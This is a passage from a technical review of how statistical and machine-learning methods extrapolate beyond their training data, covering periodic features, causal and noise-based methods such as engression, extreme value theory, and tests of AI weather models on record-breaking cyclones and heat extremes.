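Rewriting the query as an anchor and a difference helped little on its own, so most of the improvement came from the bilinear form. In the ball-striking task, masses ranged from 60 to 130 in training and from 5 to 15 in testing. The reported errors are averages over many training settings, and the other methods sometimes did well with the right settings, so a carefully tuned network might narrow the gap. The method also needs inputs that can be meaningfully subtracted. For grasping, the researchers first compressed each object's shape into a few numbers, because subtracting one raw set of surface points from another would mean little.

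A follow-up, *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, studies the same kind of missing corner when f and g may have infinitely many coordinates.

### Repeating patterns

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* trained a tanh network on sin(x) for x from −π to π, one full period, and tested it on the next period, from π to 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the sine's average size, was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. An otherwise identical network given sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

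The two features are the coordinates of a point on a circle. As x moves from π to 3π, the point retraces the circle it covered in training. For example, x = 7 has the same features as x = 7 − 2π ≈ 0.72. The test inputs are outside the training range, but their features are inside it, so the network only has to interpolate. A periodic kernel gives a Gaussian process the same ability.

The test is an easy one, since one of the two features is the answer. The feature still has to come from somewhere, though, because the data may not reveal that the function repeats. The study compares the sine with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

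x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

This polynomial differs from the sine by at most 0.007 between −π and π. It is about 11.9 at x = 2π and about 796 at x = 3π, while the sine is 0 at both. Sparse regression on powers of x predicted the next period perfectly when the data came from the polynomial, but had an error above 9,999% when the data came from the sine.

How well the data can separate the two functions depends on the noise. The study proves that for any test based on n points from the training range, there is at least one of the two functions for which the probability of a correct verdict is no more than

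Φ(√n × ε / (2σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ε is the typical difference between the functions in the training range. For evenly spread inputs, ε is about 0.00145. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 points, this probability is 59%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Reaching 95% would take more than 50,000 points.

The study concedes that without noise, a single point near the edge would be enough to tell the two candidates apart. The experiments on the sine had no noise, so the theorem doesn't explain why the network failed there. The network continued in its own way, regardless of the evidence about the two candidates. But more precise data would not settle the general question, because higher-degree Taylor polynomials match the sine even more closely. Cross-validation, which compares models on held-out points from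 the same range, chose a polynomial over the sine and cosine features in 56 of 300 trials, although the true function was a sine.

Pretrained models are already biased toward certain patterns. TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google, continued the sine data with an error of 8.9% without any special features, but it also continued the polynomial data as a sine. TabPFN had an error of 226.2% on the original inputs and 0.1% with the sine and cosine features.

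A feature that is slightly wrong can still help. In a benchmark with several periodic inputs, the error on new periods was 0.008 with the exact features, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 without the features. But the training error was 0.004 with the wrong frequency and 0.008 with the exact features, so a user who compared training errors would have picked the wrong frequency.

Supplying only some of the features can be worse than supplying none. When the output depended jointly on four periodic inputs, a network with no special features had an error of 0.353, while networks with exact features for only some of the inputs had errors between 0.503 and 0.599.

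Even with exact features, a model still has to learn from examples, and it can need many of them. In this benchmark, d periodic inputs required roughly 4ᵈ training points, or about a million for ten inputs. The user also usually has to supply the period. On sequences whose labels repeat at a fixed interval, networks given the exact period had error rates of at most 0.2% at new positions. Networks that could in principle learn the frequency from the data did not reliably find it.

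Images can benefit from a similar change of features. In one study, researchers trained a classifier to find tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals, then tested it on slides from another hospital, which used different stains. The chance that it would rate a random tumour image above a random normal one was 75% on the original slides and 98% after they re-rendered every slide in the colours of a single training image. The re-rendering relied on a physical model of dye absorption, which may not have been essential, because standardising the colours of each image worked just as well.

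### Forecasting the model's own weights

Nzoyem (2026), in *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, treats distance from the data as if it were time. The method, WeightCaster, picks an anchor point and divides the inputs into rings of equal width around it. Each ring has its own small model, which in the experiments is a line with a slope and an intercept. These two weights form a vector θ, and a fixed matrix φ carries them from one ring to the next:

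θ(next ring) = φ θ(this ring)

Training fits φ and the weights of the first ring to the data. To predict outside the training range, the method keeps applying φ until it reaches the query's ring.

The method assumes that the rule that carries the weights from ring to ring inside the training range also holds outside it, although Nzoyem says that it allows extrapolation with "no inductive biases", meaning no built-in assumptions about the function. In the running example, if the rings start from x = 0, every ring has slope 2 and intercept 0, so φ leaves both unchanged and the method predicts 30 at x = 15. For the bucket, which has the same training data, that is wrong by 10. Nzoyem says much the same about the assumption when describing the predictions as the most likely ones "under a sequence model assumption".

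Multiplying repeatedly by a fixed matrix mostly produces exponentials and waves, so the assumption is well suited to one of the two test problems, y = cos(10x) + 0.5x plus a little noise. The other problem was to predict one air-quality sensor's reading from another's, with training and test data on opposite sides of a threshold. The table gives the average squared errors, including those of engression, a method that learns the whole distribution of the output.

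| Method | Cosine, inside | Cosine, outside | Air quality, inside | Air quality, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0002 | 2.37 | 0.318 | 0.228 |
| Gaussian process | 0.00002 | 1.40 | 0.320 | 0.705 |
| Engression | 0.508 | 1.32 | 0.324 | 0.160 |
| WeightCaster | 0.0019 | 0.35 | 0.348 | 0.138 |

WeightCaster had the lowest error outside the training range on both problems. But its error of 0.35 on the cosine problem means it only partly continued the wave, since the line 0.5x, which ignores the wave, would have an error of about 0.5. The Gaussian process's large error suggests that it lacked a periodic kernel, which would have suited this problem well.

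The user also has to choose the anchor, the ring width and the distance measure. Nzoyem placed the anchor at the average input for the cosine and at the smallest input for the sensors, and calls the need to tune so many settings a critical limitation. These choices are also assumptions, because they determine which inputs share a model. For example, the best linear model of the two-input function x₁ × x₂ on a full circle around the origin is zero everywhere, so φ would have no pattern to continue. Both of Nzoyem's tests had only one input. The method's error bars were about as narrow outside the training range as inside it, although Nzoyem says that carefully tuning another setting can address this.

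### Do economic models transfer better?

Economists often prefer a formula with a few parameters to a flexible learner because they expect the formula to predict better in new settings. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two black-box methods, a random forest and kernel regression. The task was to predict a lottery's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that people consider as good as the lottery.

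The black boxes predicted better when the training and test data came from the same group of people, but the economic models were more reliable when trained on one group and tested on another. For each method, the researchers calculated a range that should contain its error on a new group with a chosen probability. The ranges overlapped, but the black boxes' ranges were wider and reached substantially higher errors.

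The black boxes seem to have trouble with new lotteries rather than with new people. The usual explanation would be that flexible methods learn quirks of the people they train on, but when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the ranges became nearly identical for all the methods. When they instead trained on some lotteries and tested on others, the economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main comparison.

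Random forests and kernel regression can't predict more than the largest training output, whereas expected utility can. In a simple version, the value of a prize z is √z, and a 50% chance of winning 100 has a certainty equivalent of (0.5 × √100)² = 25. The same formula gives 250 for a 50% chance of winning 1,000, even if the data contain no prize that large. This prediction assumes that people value large and small prizes according to the same curve, which might not be true.

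The latest account of the study, in the dissertation *Computational Methods in Economics* (2026), is more cautious. Wu, who wrote it and co-authored the study, calls the results "suggestive evidence" that the black boxes' advantage does not reliably carry over to new settings. In the 2024 version, the basic guarantee for the error ranges assumes that the new group of people is a random draw from the same population of groups as the earlier ones. Extending the guarantee to a group unlike any of those would require a further assumption.

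## Causal mechanisms and noise: when knowing how the data arose extends the range

Expected utility is both a formula that fits people's choices and a theory of how they make them. A theory of how outputs arise can justify predictions outside the training data, but how far outside depends on how much of the mechanism the theory specifies.

### What an intervention leaves unchanged

A structural causal model lists, for each variable, the other variables and the noise that determine it. Suppose that doctors prescribe a blood-pressure drug as follows:

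dose = 5 + severity + habit

fall in blood pressure = 2 × dose − 2 × severity

Severity is how ill the patient is compared with the average, and nobody records it. Habit is the doctor's tendency to prescribe more or less than colleagues do. The two are independent, and each is spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, so doses run from 0 to 10 mg.

Sicker patients receive more of the drug but respond less, so the average fall among patients who receive dose x is x + 5. An intervention replaces one line of the model and leaves the rest unchanged. If a trial gives every patient dose x regardless of severity, the average fall is 2x. At 10 mg, the average fall is 15 in the medical records but would be 20 in a trial.

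An analyst can use the doctors' habits to find the effect of 2 per mg without a trial. Substituting the first line into the second gives a fall of 10 + 2 × habit, so a doctor who prescribes 1 mg more than colleagues sees a fall 2 units larger. Economists call a variable like habit an instrument, because it affects the outcome only through the dose and is unrelated to severity.

The second line stays the same when we set the dose by hand, but the data show its form only from 0 to 10 mg. At 15 mg the average fall could be 30, or it could still be 20 if no receptors are left for the drug to act on.

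Pfister and Bühlmann point out that "extrapolation" has two meanings here. In causal inference, it sometimes means going from records to an intervention, such as from 15 to 20 at a dose of 10 mg. It can also mean going to a dose outside the data, such as 15 mg. Most work of the first kind assumes that the doses of interest occur in the data, so it does not address the second. A causal model at least gives the second question a meaning, because "the average fall if we set the dose to 15 mg" has a definite value even if no patient ever received that dose.

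Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study when a predictor can have a low worst-case error over a set of possible interventions. If at least one of the interventions breaks the link between the input and the hidden variables, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal function. In the example, the rule x + 5 has a mean squared error of 4.2 on ordinary patients, and the causal rule 2x has 8.3. But if a trial sets the dose to 10 mg, the error of x + 5 rises to 33, while that of 2x stays at 8.3.

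This advantage requires knowing the causal function at the new inputs. As in the non-causal case, knowing that the function is continuous is not enough. Christiansen and colleagues prove that outside the support of the training data, any predictor's worst-case error can exceed the best possible worst-case error by any amount, even if the data fully determine the causal function inside the support.

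The same problem can arise one step earlier, in how the doctors' habits affect the dose. Suppose a new policy changes those habits beyond anything in the records. If the effect of habit on dose could be any continuous function, nobody knows which doses will follow. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when there are hidden variables such as severity, every predictor except the causal function can then do arbitrarily badly, even if the causal function is known to be a straight line.

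Their own method, NILE, adds the assumption that the function is linear outside the training range. It uses an instrument to fit a smooth curve inside the range, then extends the curve along its tangent at each end. With enough data, it would predict 30 for the drug at 15 mg. Christiansen and colleagues consider linear extension reasonable when no specific knowledge is available, but note that any other rule that determines the function outside the range would also work.

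The simulations testing NILE used datasets of 200 points whose true functions were straight beyond the middle 90% of the inputs. When hidden variables were present, NILE had lower errors outside the training range than a flexible instrument-based method, but slightly higher errors inside it. Without hidden variables, NILE did no better than an ordinary regression continued in a straight line. So the causal part of the method corrected the curve inside the data, and the linear assumption, which was true in these simulations, extended the curve beyond the data.

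### Physical laws

A physical law supplies the formula needed to extrapolate. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of measuring the gravitational constant in a laboratory and then using it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. They say such extrapolation generally works well when the mechanism is known but is much harder in noisy, complex or chaotic settings.

A law looks like any other formula with a few unknown constants, but the evidence for its form comes from outside the dataset. For example, the orbits of planets show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which laboratory measurements alone would not show. Physics-based weather models depend on laws in the same way.

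A law can fail outside the range where people established it. Near the ground, the energy needed to lift an object is its weight times the height. In a building 100 metres tall, this rule is off by less than 0.002%, which is too little for ordinary measurements to detect. At a height of 6,371 km, which is one Earth radius, it gives twice the true energy because it treats gravity as constant.

Even a law of the right form may contain constants that the training data barely determine. The liver removes some substances, including alcohol, with enzymes that have a maximum rate. If a drug enters the blood at rate R, its level settles at

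level = K × R / (V − R)

where V is the maximum rate of removal and K is another constant. In the table, K equals V, and the first column of levels shows the limit in which the enzymes have no maximum.

| Rate R | No maximum | V = 20 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 16.4 | 90 |

If the data include only rates up to 1, measurements with 10% errors would hardly distinguish the three cases. But at a rate of 9, the predicted levels differ by a factor of ten. With V = 10, a rate of 10 or more makes the level rise without limit, so a flat prediction would be dangerously wrong.

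### Extrapolating through an intermediate step

A complete law is rarely available, but a partial mechanism can be enough. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider an action A that affects an outcome Y only through an intermediate quantity Z:

Z = M × A + V

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

M is a constant, or a matrix if there are several actions. V and U are noise terms that may depend on each other but not on the action. The function ℓ can have almost any shape, but the action must affect Z linearly.

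Suppose a drug works by changing a hormone level. The action is the dose, which ranges from 0 to 10 mg. M is 1, and V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. About 5% of patients who receive 10 mg have a hormone change above 15, and their outcomes provide information about ℓ beyond 15.

If the hormone change is recorded, the average outcome at 15 mg can be calculated in four steps:

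1. Regress the hormone change on the dose to find M.
2. Subtract M × dose from each patient's hormone change, which leaves that patient's V.
3. Fit the outcome as a function of the hormone change plus a separate function of V. The second function absorbs the hidden link between V and U, as long as that link is unrelated to the dose.
4. Average ℓ(15 + V) over all the patients' values of V.

This approach can predict outside the support of the action, but not outside the support of Z. If V can take any value, every hormone change is possible in training, so the data determine ℓ everywhere. Because the dose has a linear effect, we can then work out which hormone changes will become common at 15 mg.

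In a finite sample, the evidence quickly becomes sparse. At 15 mg, about 5% of patients would have a hormone change above 20, compared with 0.04% at 10 mg.

Recording the intermediate quantity is essential. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this kind can have the same average outcome for every action in training but different averages for other actions. Regressing the outcome on the dose alone therefore can't determine the average outcome for those other actions, even if V can take any value.

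In many applications, Z is hidden and people observe only a complicated function of it, X = g(Z), such as an image. Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses X into a few numbers and then reconstructs X from them. They add a penalty that pushes the average of those numbers to be a linear function of the action. They prove that if an encoder meets this condition exactly and loses no information about Z, it recovers Z up to a linear change of scale and a shift. This is enough because the function ℓ can adapt to the new units, just as it could if a temperature were recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

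The proof requires at least as many independent actions as hidden quantities, some smoothness, and an X with no noise of its own. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025), which also uses autoencoders, handles noisy versions of X, but it studies interventions on the hidden quantity itself.

All the experiments by Saengkyongam and colleagues use simulated data that satisfy their assumptions. In one, the function was ℓ(z) = −2z + 10 sin(z), which repeatedly changes direction. An ordinary network trained on the action alone failed outside the training range. The new method extrapolated almost perfectly when the training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2, and less well when the range was narrower. Another experiment used two, four or ten actions, with training values between −1 and 1 and test values between −3 and −1. The method had a much lower error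 than the ordinary network, and did about as well as a version given the true Z.

### Engression: noise that reaches past the edge

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, show that extrapolation is sometimes possible even when nobody records the intermediate quantity. They assume that noise enters before the function acts:

Y = g(X + noise)

Noise is called pre-additive when it is added to the input before the mechanism acts on it. Suppose a timer controls a tap that fills a bucket at two litres a minute, but the tap can run for up to a minute more or less than the timer is set for. When the timer is set to 10 minutes, the tap runs for between 9 and 11, so a 21-litre bucket sometimes fills up even though no one ever set the timer above 10. If the noise came from measuring the water inaccurately instead, the tap would never run for more than 10 minutes, and the data would contain no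 sign of the bucket's limit.

Each trial's noise is unknown, but we can work out its distribution if g always increases. Suppose g(x) = x² and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x = 8, the median output is 64 and a quarter of the outputs are above 72.25. The median output reaches 72.25 at x = 8.5, so a quarter of the noise values must be above 0.5. At x = 10, a quarter of the outputs are above 110.25, so g(10.5) must be 110.25. The largest output at x = 10 is 121, which is g(11).

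Shen and Meinshausen prove that this works in general. If the training support ends at x_max and the noise goes up to η_max, the full distribution of outputs determines g up to

x_max + η_max

which is 11 here. The theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric, that g is smooth, strictly monotone and nonlinear, and that the training inputs have no lower limit. More noise extends the range. If the noise has no upper limit, the training distribution determines g everywhere.

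The range also depends on which feature of the output we predict. The median at x is g(x), so it is identified up to x = 11. The 90th percentile is g(x + 0.8), which is identified only up to x = 10.2. The mean involves g at every value from x − 1 to x + 1, so it isn't exactly identified anywhere beyond x = 10. But if the slope of g is also limited, the possible values of the mean differ only slightly just beyond x = 10. The table shows how far apart two predictions can be if both fit the training distribution and the slope of g is between 0 and 2.

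| x | Regression on the mean or median alone | Engression, median | Engression, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The noise gains one unit of x, which matters a lot at 11 but makes little difference at 15.

To use this information, a method has to learn the whole distribution of outputs. Standard training with squared error learns only the mean and discards the rest. In engression, a neural network receives the input x and a random number ε, and returns a random output g(x, ε). The training loss is the average of

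|Y − g(x, ε)| − ½ |g(x, ε) − g(x, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent random numbers. The first term penalises outputs that are far from the observed ones, and the second rewards variety. Suppose that the true output at some x is 0 half the time and 2 half the time. A network that always returns 1 has a loss of 1. A network that returns 0 and 2 equally often has a loss of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the lowest possible. In general, only the true distribution minimises this loss.

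In simulations with four increasing functions, the training inputs ended at 2 and the noise rarely exceeded about 2. Over 20 runs, engression's predicted medians were nearly identical and correct up to about x = 4, then began to spread out. Predictions from ordinary networks with the same architecture spread out immediately beyond 2. With more noise, engression stayed accurate further out.

Shen and Meinshausen then took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They predicted each variable from the other, cut each dataset at five points, and trained on one side and tested on the other. This gave 590 tests, all outside the training range. They chose the neural networks' settings by cross-validation inside the training range. The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above the best method's in the same test.

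| Method | More than 10% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 3% |
| Network, absolute error | 44% | 9% |
| Network, squared error | 56% | 25% |
| Linear regression | 54% | 11% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 13% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 28% |

This is strong evidence that engression is useful in practice, but weaker evidence that the noise enters first in these datasets. Nearly every pair appears in both directions, and the assumption can't fully hold in both unless the relation is linear, so something else must contribute to the results. Linear regression also did fairly well, which suggests that many of the relations were close to straight outside the training range, and engression tends to continue in a straight line when its assumption fails.

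### When the noise enters after the function

Standard regression assumes Y = g(X) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen prove that with noise of this kind, knowing that g is increasing puts no limit on its values outside the support, even if we know the full distribution of outputs.

They also proved what happens when engression wrongly assumes that the noise enters first, in the case where the true function is quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. As the sample grows, engression converges to the straight line through the average outputs at those two inputs. If the function is x + x² and the inputs are 8 and 10, the line is 19x − 80. It predicts 205 at x = 15, where the true value is 240.

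The method fits a straight line because noise added after the function gives the outputs the same spread at both inputs. Noise added before a curved function would give a larger spread where the curve is steeper, so only a straight line is consistent with equal spreads. The theorem doesn't cover larger sets of inputs, where a straight line may not fit the averages.

If the noise does enter first, the same two inputs are enough to recover the whole quadratic. The errors in the estimated coefficients shrink at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data halves the bound on the error. Ordinary regression could not recover the quadratic from two inputs with any amount of data, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

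We can also use the spread to partly check the assumption. If g(x) = x² and noise between −1 and 1 is added to x before squaring, the outputs span 8 units at x = 2 and 40 units at x = 10. If the measured spread were the same at both inputs, we could reject this model. The check can't rule out every alternative, because noise added after the function might also grow with x.

The requirement that g is monotone matters too, which may be why engression fitted Nzoyem's cosine wave so badly even inside the training range.

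### From single drugs to combinations

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* applies the same idea to inputs that occur only one at a time in training. For example, researchers may have tested many drugs alone and want to predict the effects of combinations.

Suppose the response to two drugs is g(dose A + dose B + noise), with each dose between 0 and 1 and noise of up to 1. Even when each patient receives only one drug, the sum in brackets can reach 2. The data therefore contain information about g(2), which is the median response to full doses of both drugs. If g is the exponential function, that response is 7.4. Adding the drugs' separate effects on the median gives only 2.7 + 2.7 − 1 = 4.4.

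The method, DExtrI, combines a separate function for each input with one or more interaction terms of this form. Its theorem guarantees the full distribution of outputs for every combination of the single doses seen in training, but only under demanding conditions: the noise must have no upper or lower limit, the interaction part must increase with the noise, and each interaction function must be a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials. The neural networks used in practice don't enforce all these conditions.

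In a cancer-drug dataset with 38 drugs, the researchers trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and tested on 358,560 measurements of combinations. DExtrI had a squared error of 1.05 times the variance of the training outputs, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for a purely additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network, so even the best error was large. On a second drug dataset, DExtrI's error was 0.82, higher than the additive network's 0.73 and the ordinary network's 0.81.

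The researchers also predicted how well small neural networks would perform with new combinations of training settings. They had only 39 measurements for each of eight tasks, and varied one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven tasks, though sometimes by a tiny margin. On the eighth, it had the highest error of the five methods. The researchers attribute this to the settings having almost no effect on that task.

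### Progression and the theory of extremes

Engression and DExtrI make assumptions about how each output arises. Extreme value theory instead makes assumptions about how often large values occur. For most common distributions, the values above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The constant σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape of the tail. If γ is positive, very large values are relatively common. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ), and if γ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit. Statisticians estimate both constants from the largest values in the sample, then use the formula to estimate how rare even larger values are.

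Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, use this for regression. They put the input and the output on a common scale based on rarity. A value that a variable exceeds with probability p, for p below one half, becomes ln(1/(2p)). On this scale, called the Laplace scale, extreme value theory implies that for many models the median output at a large input x* is close to

a x* + b (x*)^β

where a is between −1 and 1 and β is at least 0 but below 1. As the input grows, this comes closer and closer to the line a x* in relative terms, unless a is zero.

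Suppose that the input exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and the output is e^x. In a sample of 1,000 points, the largest input is typically around 7 and the largest output around 1,000. For a query at x = 8, the method works as follows:

1. The fitted tail of the inputs shows that about 1 in 2,981 inputs is larger than 8, which corresponds to 7.3 on the Laplace scale.
2. The relation on that scale is a line with slope 1, so the predicted output is also at 7.3.
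3. The fitted tail of the outputs shows that 1 in 2,981 of them is larger than 2,981, so this is the prediction.

The true value, e^8, is also 2,981. A random forest could not have predicted more than the largest output in the sample. Progression continued the exponential growth correctly without assuming an exponential function, because the tail of the outputs reflected that growth.

This handles queries outside the sampled range but inside the support, such as the one at 8. Disjoint support is a different problem. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an input above 15 has probability zero, and 15 has no finite place on the Laplace scale. Engelke and colleagues defend the focus on the sampled range, arguing that flexible methods have trouble wherever data are scarce, even inside the support.

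Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of their approximation stays small beyond the sample, up to a limit that depends on the sample size. They give conditions under which this holds for noise added after the function, and the method also applies to noise added before it. The method uses a random forest where data are plentiful and moves smoothly to the extrapolation formula near the edge. A second version handles several inputs by assuming that their contributions add up. The guarantee still depends on the tails keeping their form. If the output in the example stopped rising at 1,500, a sample of 1,000 points would often contain no sign of it.

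Extreme value theory can also justify a flat prediction. Engelke and colleagues describe a classifier for very large inputs that uses only an input's direction from the origin, not its distance, so it makes the same prediction at (30, 40) as at (300, 400). It is trained only on the most extreme points in the sample. The method requires that the tails of each class's input distribution keep the same shape at larger scales, and that the ratio of the classes among extreme inputs settles to a constant. Under these and some technical conditions, the error rate of the best classifier of this kind approaches the lowest possible as inputs become more extreme. A similar method exists for predicting numbers when the output has a fixed range.

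## Weather models tested on record-breaking events: is there a ceiling at the training maximum?

Extreme value theory can estimate how rare a record heatwave is, but weather forecasting requires predicting when and where a particular one will occur. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations still apply when conditions exceed the historical record. AI weather models match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores, but they learn from past weather alone. Record-breaking events therefore test whether they can predict something more extreme than their training data.

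### How an AI weather model learns

FourCastNet, one of the first AI weather models, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables, such as wind and pressure, at every point of a global grid. It is trained to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast five days ahead, it runs 20 times, using each prediction as the input for the next. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

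A new record is above every training output for that place. A random forest trained only on that place's past could never predict one. A neural network could, but its predictions might still flatten. Errors also carry over from step to step. If the forecast wrongly stops a storm from strengthening in one six-hour step, the next step starts from a storm that is too weak.

### A training set without strong cyclones

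Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. The researchers trained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- all the data
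- the data without any moment when the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) somewhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5
- a set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones and lost other moments at random
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with a central pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

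Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of these storms. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, and Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give its ERA5 pressure as 960 hPa in SIAM News. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late. All the forecasts from networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly strengthening, but stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

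The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones matched its strengthening for about a day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, the starting state was already outside the training range, and the networks predicted that the storm would weaken. The first result looks like saturation and the second is closer to reversion, although those forecasts moved back towards familiar storms rather than average weather.

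The networks that lost a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on everything, so a smaller training set can't explain the failure. A general lack of skill can't explain it either, because the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted weaker storms, everyday global weather and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others did. The usual average scores would therefore not have revealed the problem. Real cyclones also nearly satisfy a physical relation between wind and pressure. All the networks checked for this relation violated it near the storm's centre, including those that forecast strong storms well, so the violation doesn't explain the failure either.

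### Learning from other regions

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. These examples did not help the networks forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and their winds get stronger as the pressure falls. Storms outside the tropics depend on other processes and often combine low pressure with weak winds. A Category 5 cyclone was therefore out-of-combination for these networks, whose training data contained very low pressures and tropical cyclones but never the two together.

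Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. One group of networks was trained without strong western Pacific cyclones but with strong Atlantic ones, and another group was trained the other way around. Both groups predicted that all the storms in the region where they lacked strong examples would strengthen, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. They did worse on the rest, possibly because their training data had fewer strong cyclones overall. This transfer surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

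A real storm later gave similar evidence. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). The storm's rainfall was twice the highest in the training data for that region. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it accurately up to eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast the storm but underestimated its rainfall.

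The researchers attribute the success to "translocation", or learning from similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. They support this with further training experiments and an analysis of which parts of the input affected the forecast. They found no evidence that the models had learned from weaker storms. The forecasts were poor even for events in the tail of the global distribution, and the rarity of such events in the training data only partly explained this.

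### The records of 2020

Single storms and one older model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, instead examined records over all land except Antarctica. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 as the record. In 2020, temperatures broke the heat records 162,751 times and the cold records 32,991 times, and wind speeds broke the wind records 53,345 times. A single heatwave can account for many of these counts, because it can break records in many neighbouring cells and at several times.

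One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Over all of 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate on heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lead times. The AI models also predicted too few records.

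The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models mostly forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm. HRES had nearly constant errors for cold records and only mildly underestimated other records. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had an implicit soft cap near the most extreme training value, and they call this a structural extrapolation problem.

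The ranking was the same in 2018 and when versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were run on ECMWF's operational data. However, the link to the training maximum is weaker because GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019. A value in 2020 could therefore beat the 1979–2017 record and still be below a 2018 or 2019 value for the same place in GraphCast's training data.

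The published literature mostly agrees with the ranking. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. Only a handful dealt explicitly with record-breaking events, and in those, physics-based models generally did better. But nearly all of these studies tested AI models that give a single forecast and learn by minimising squared error, and such models predict an average.

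### Why an average underpredicts selected extremes

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) argues that errors growing with the margin do not prove that a cap exists. Small uncertainties about today's weather grow into a range of possible outcomes a few days later. Under squared error, the best single forecast is the mean of those outcomes. If we look only at days that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low.

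Suppose that, given everything anyone can know today, Thursday's temperature will be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C, all equally likely. The best forecast under squared error is 40. Suppose also that the local record is 39, and that this situation occurs many times:

| Days included | Average temperature | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Above the record | 42 | 40 | −2 |
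| More than 2 °C above it | 43 | 40 | −3 |
| More than 4 °C above it | 44 | 40 | −4 |

The error grows linearly with the margin, even though the forecast is perfect and itself above the record. The forecast averages over all five outcomes, but selecting the hot days discards the low outcomes, and raising the threshold discards more of them. This holds for any range of outcomes, as long as the information behind the forecast stays the same. Real studies combine many places and situations, so their error curves may not follow this pattern exactly.

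A forecaster who always gives the mean also predicts too few records. If the record in the example were 41, two days in five would break it, but a forecaster who always said 40 would never predict one. A forecaster who drew one of the five outcomes at random would predict records at the right rate, though often on the wrong days.

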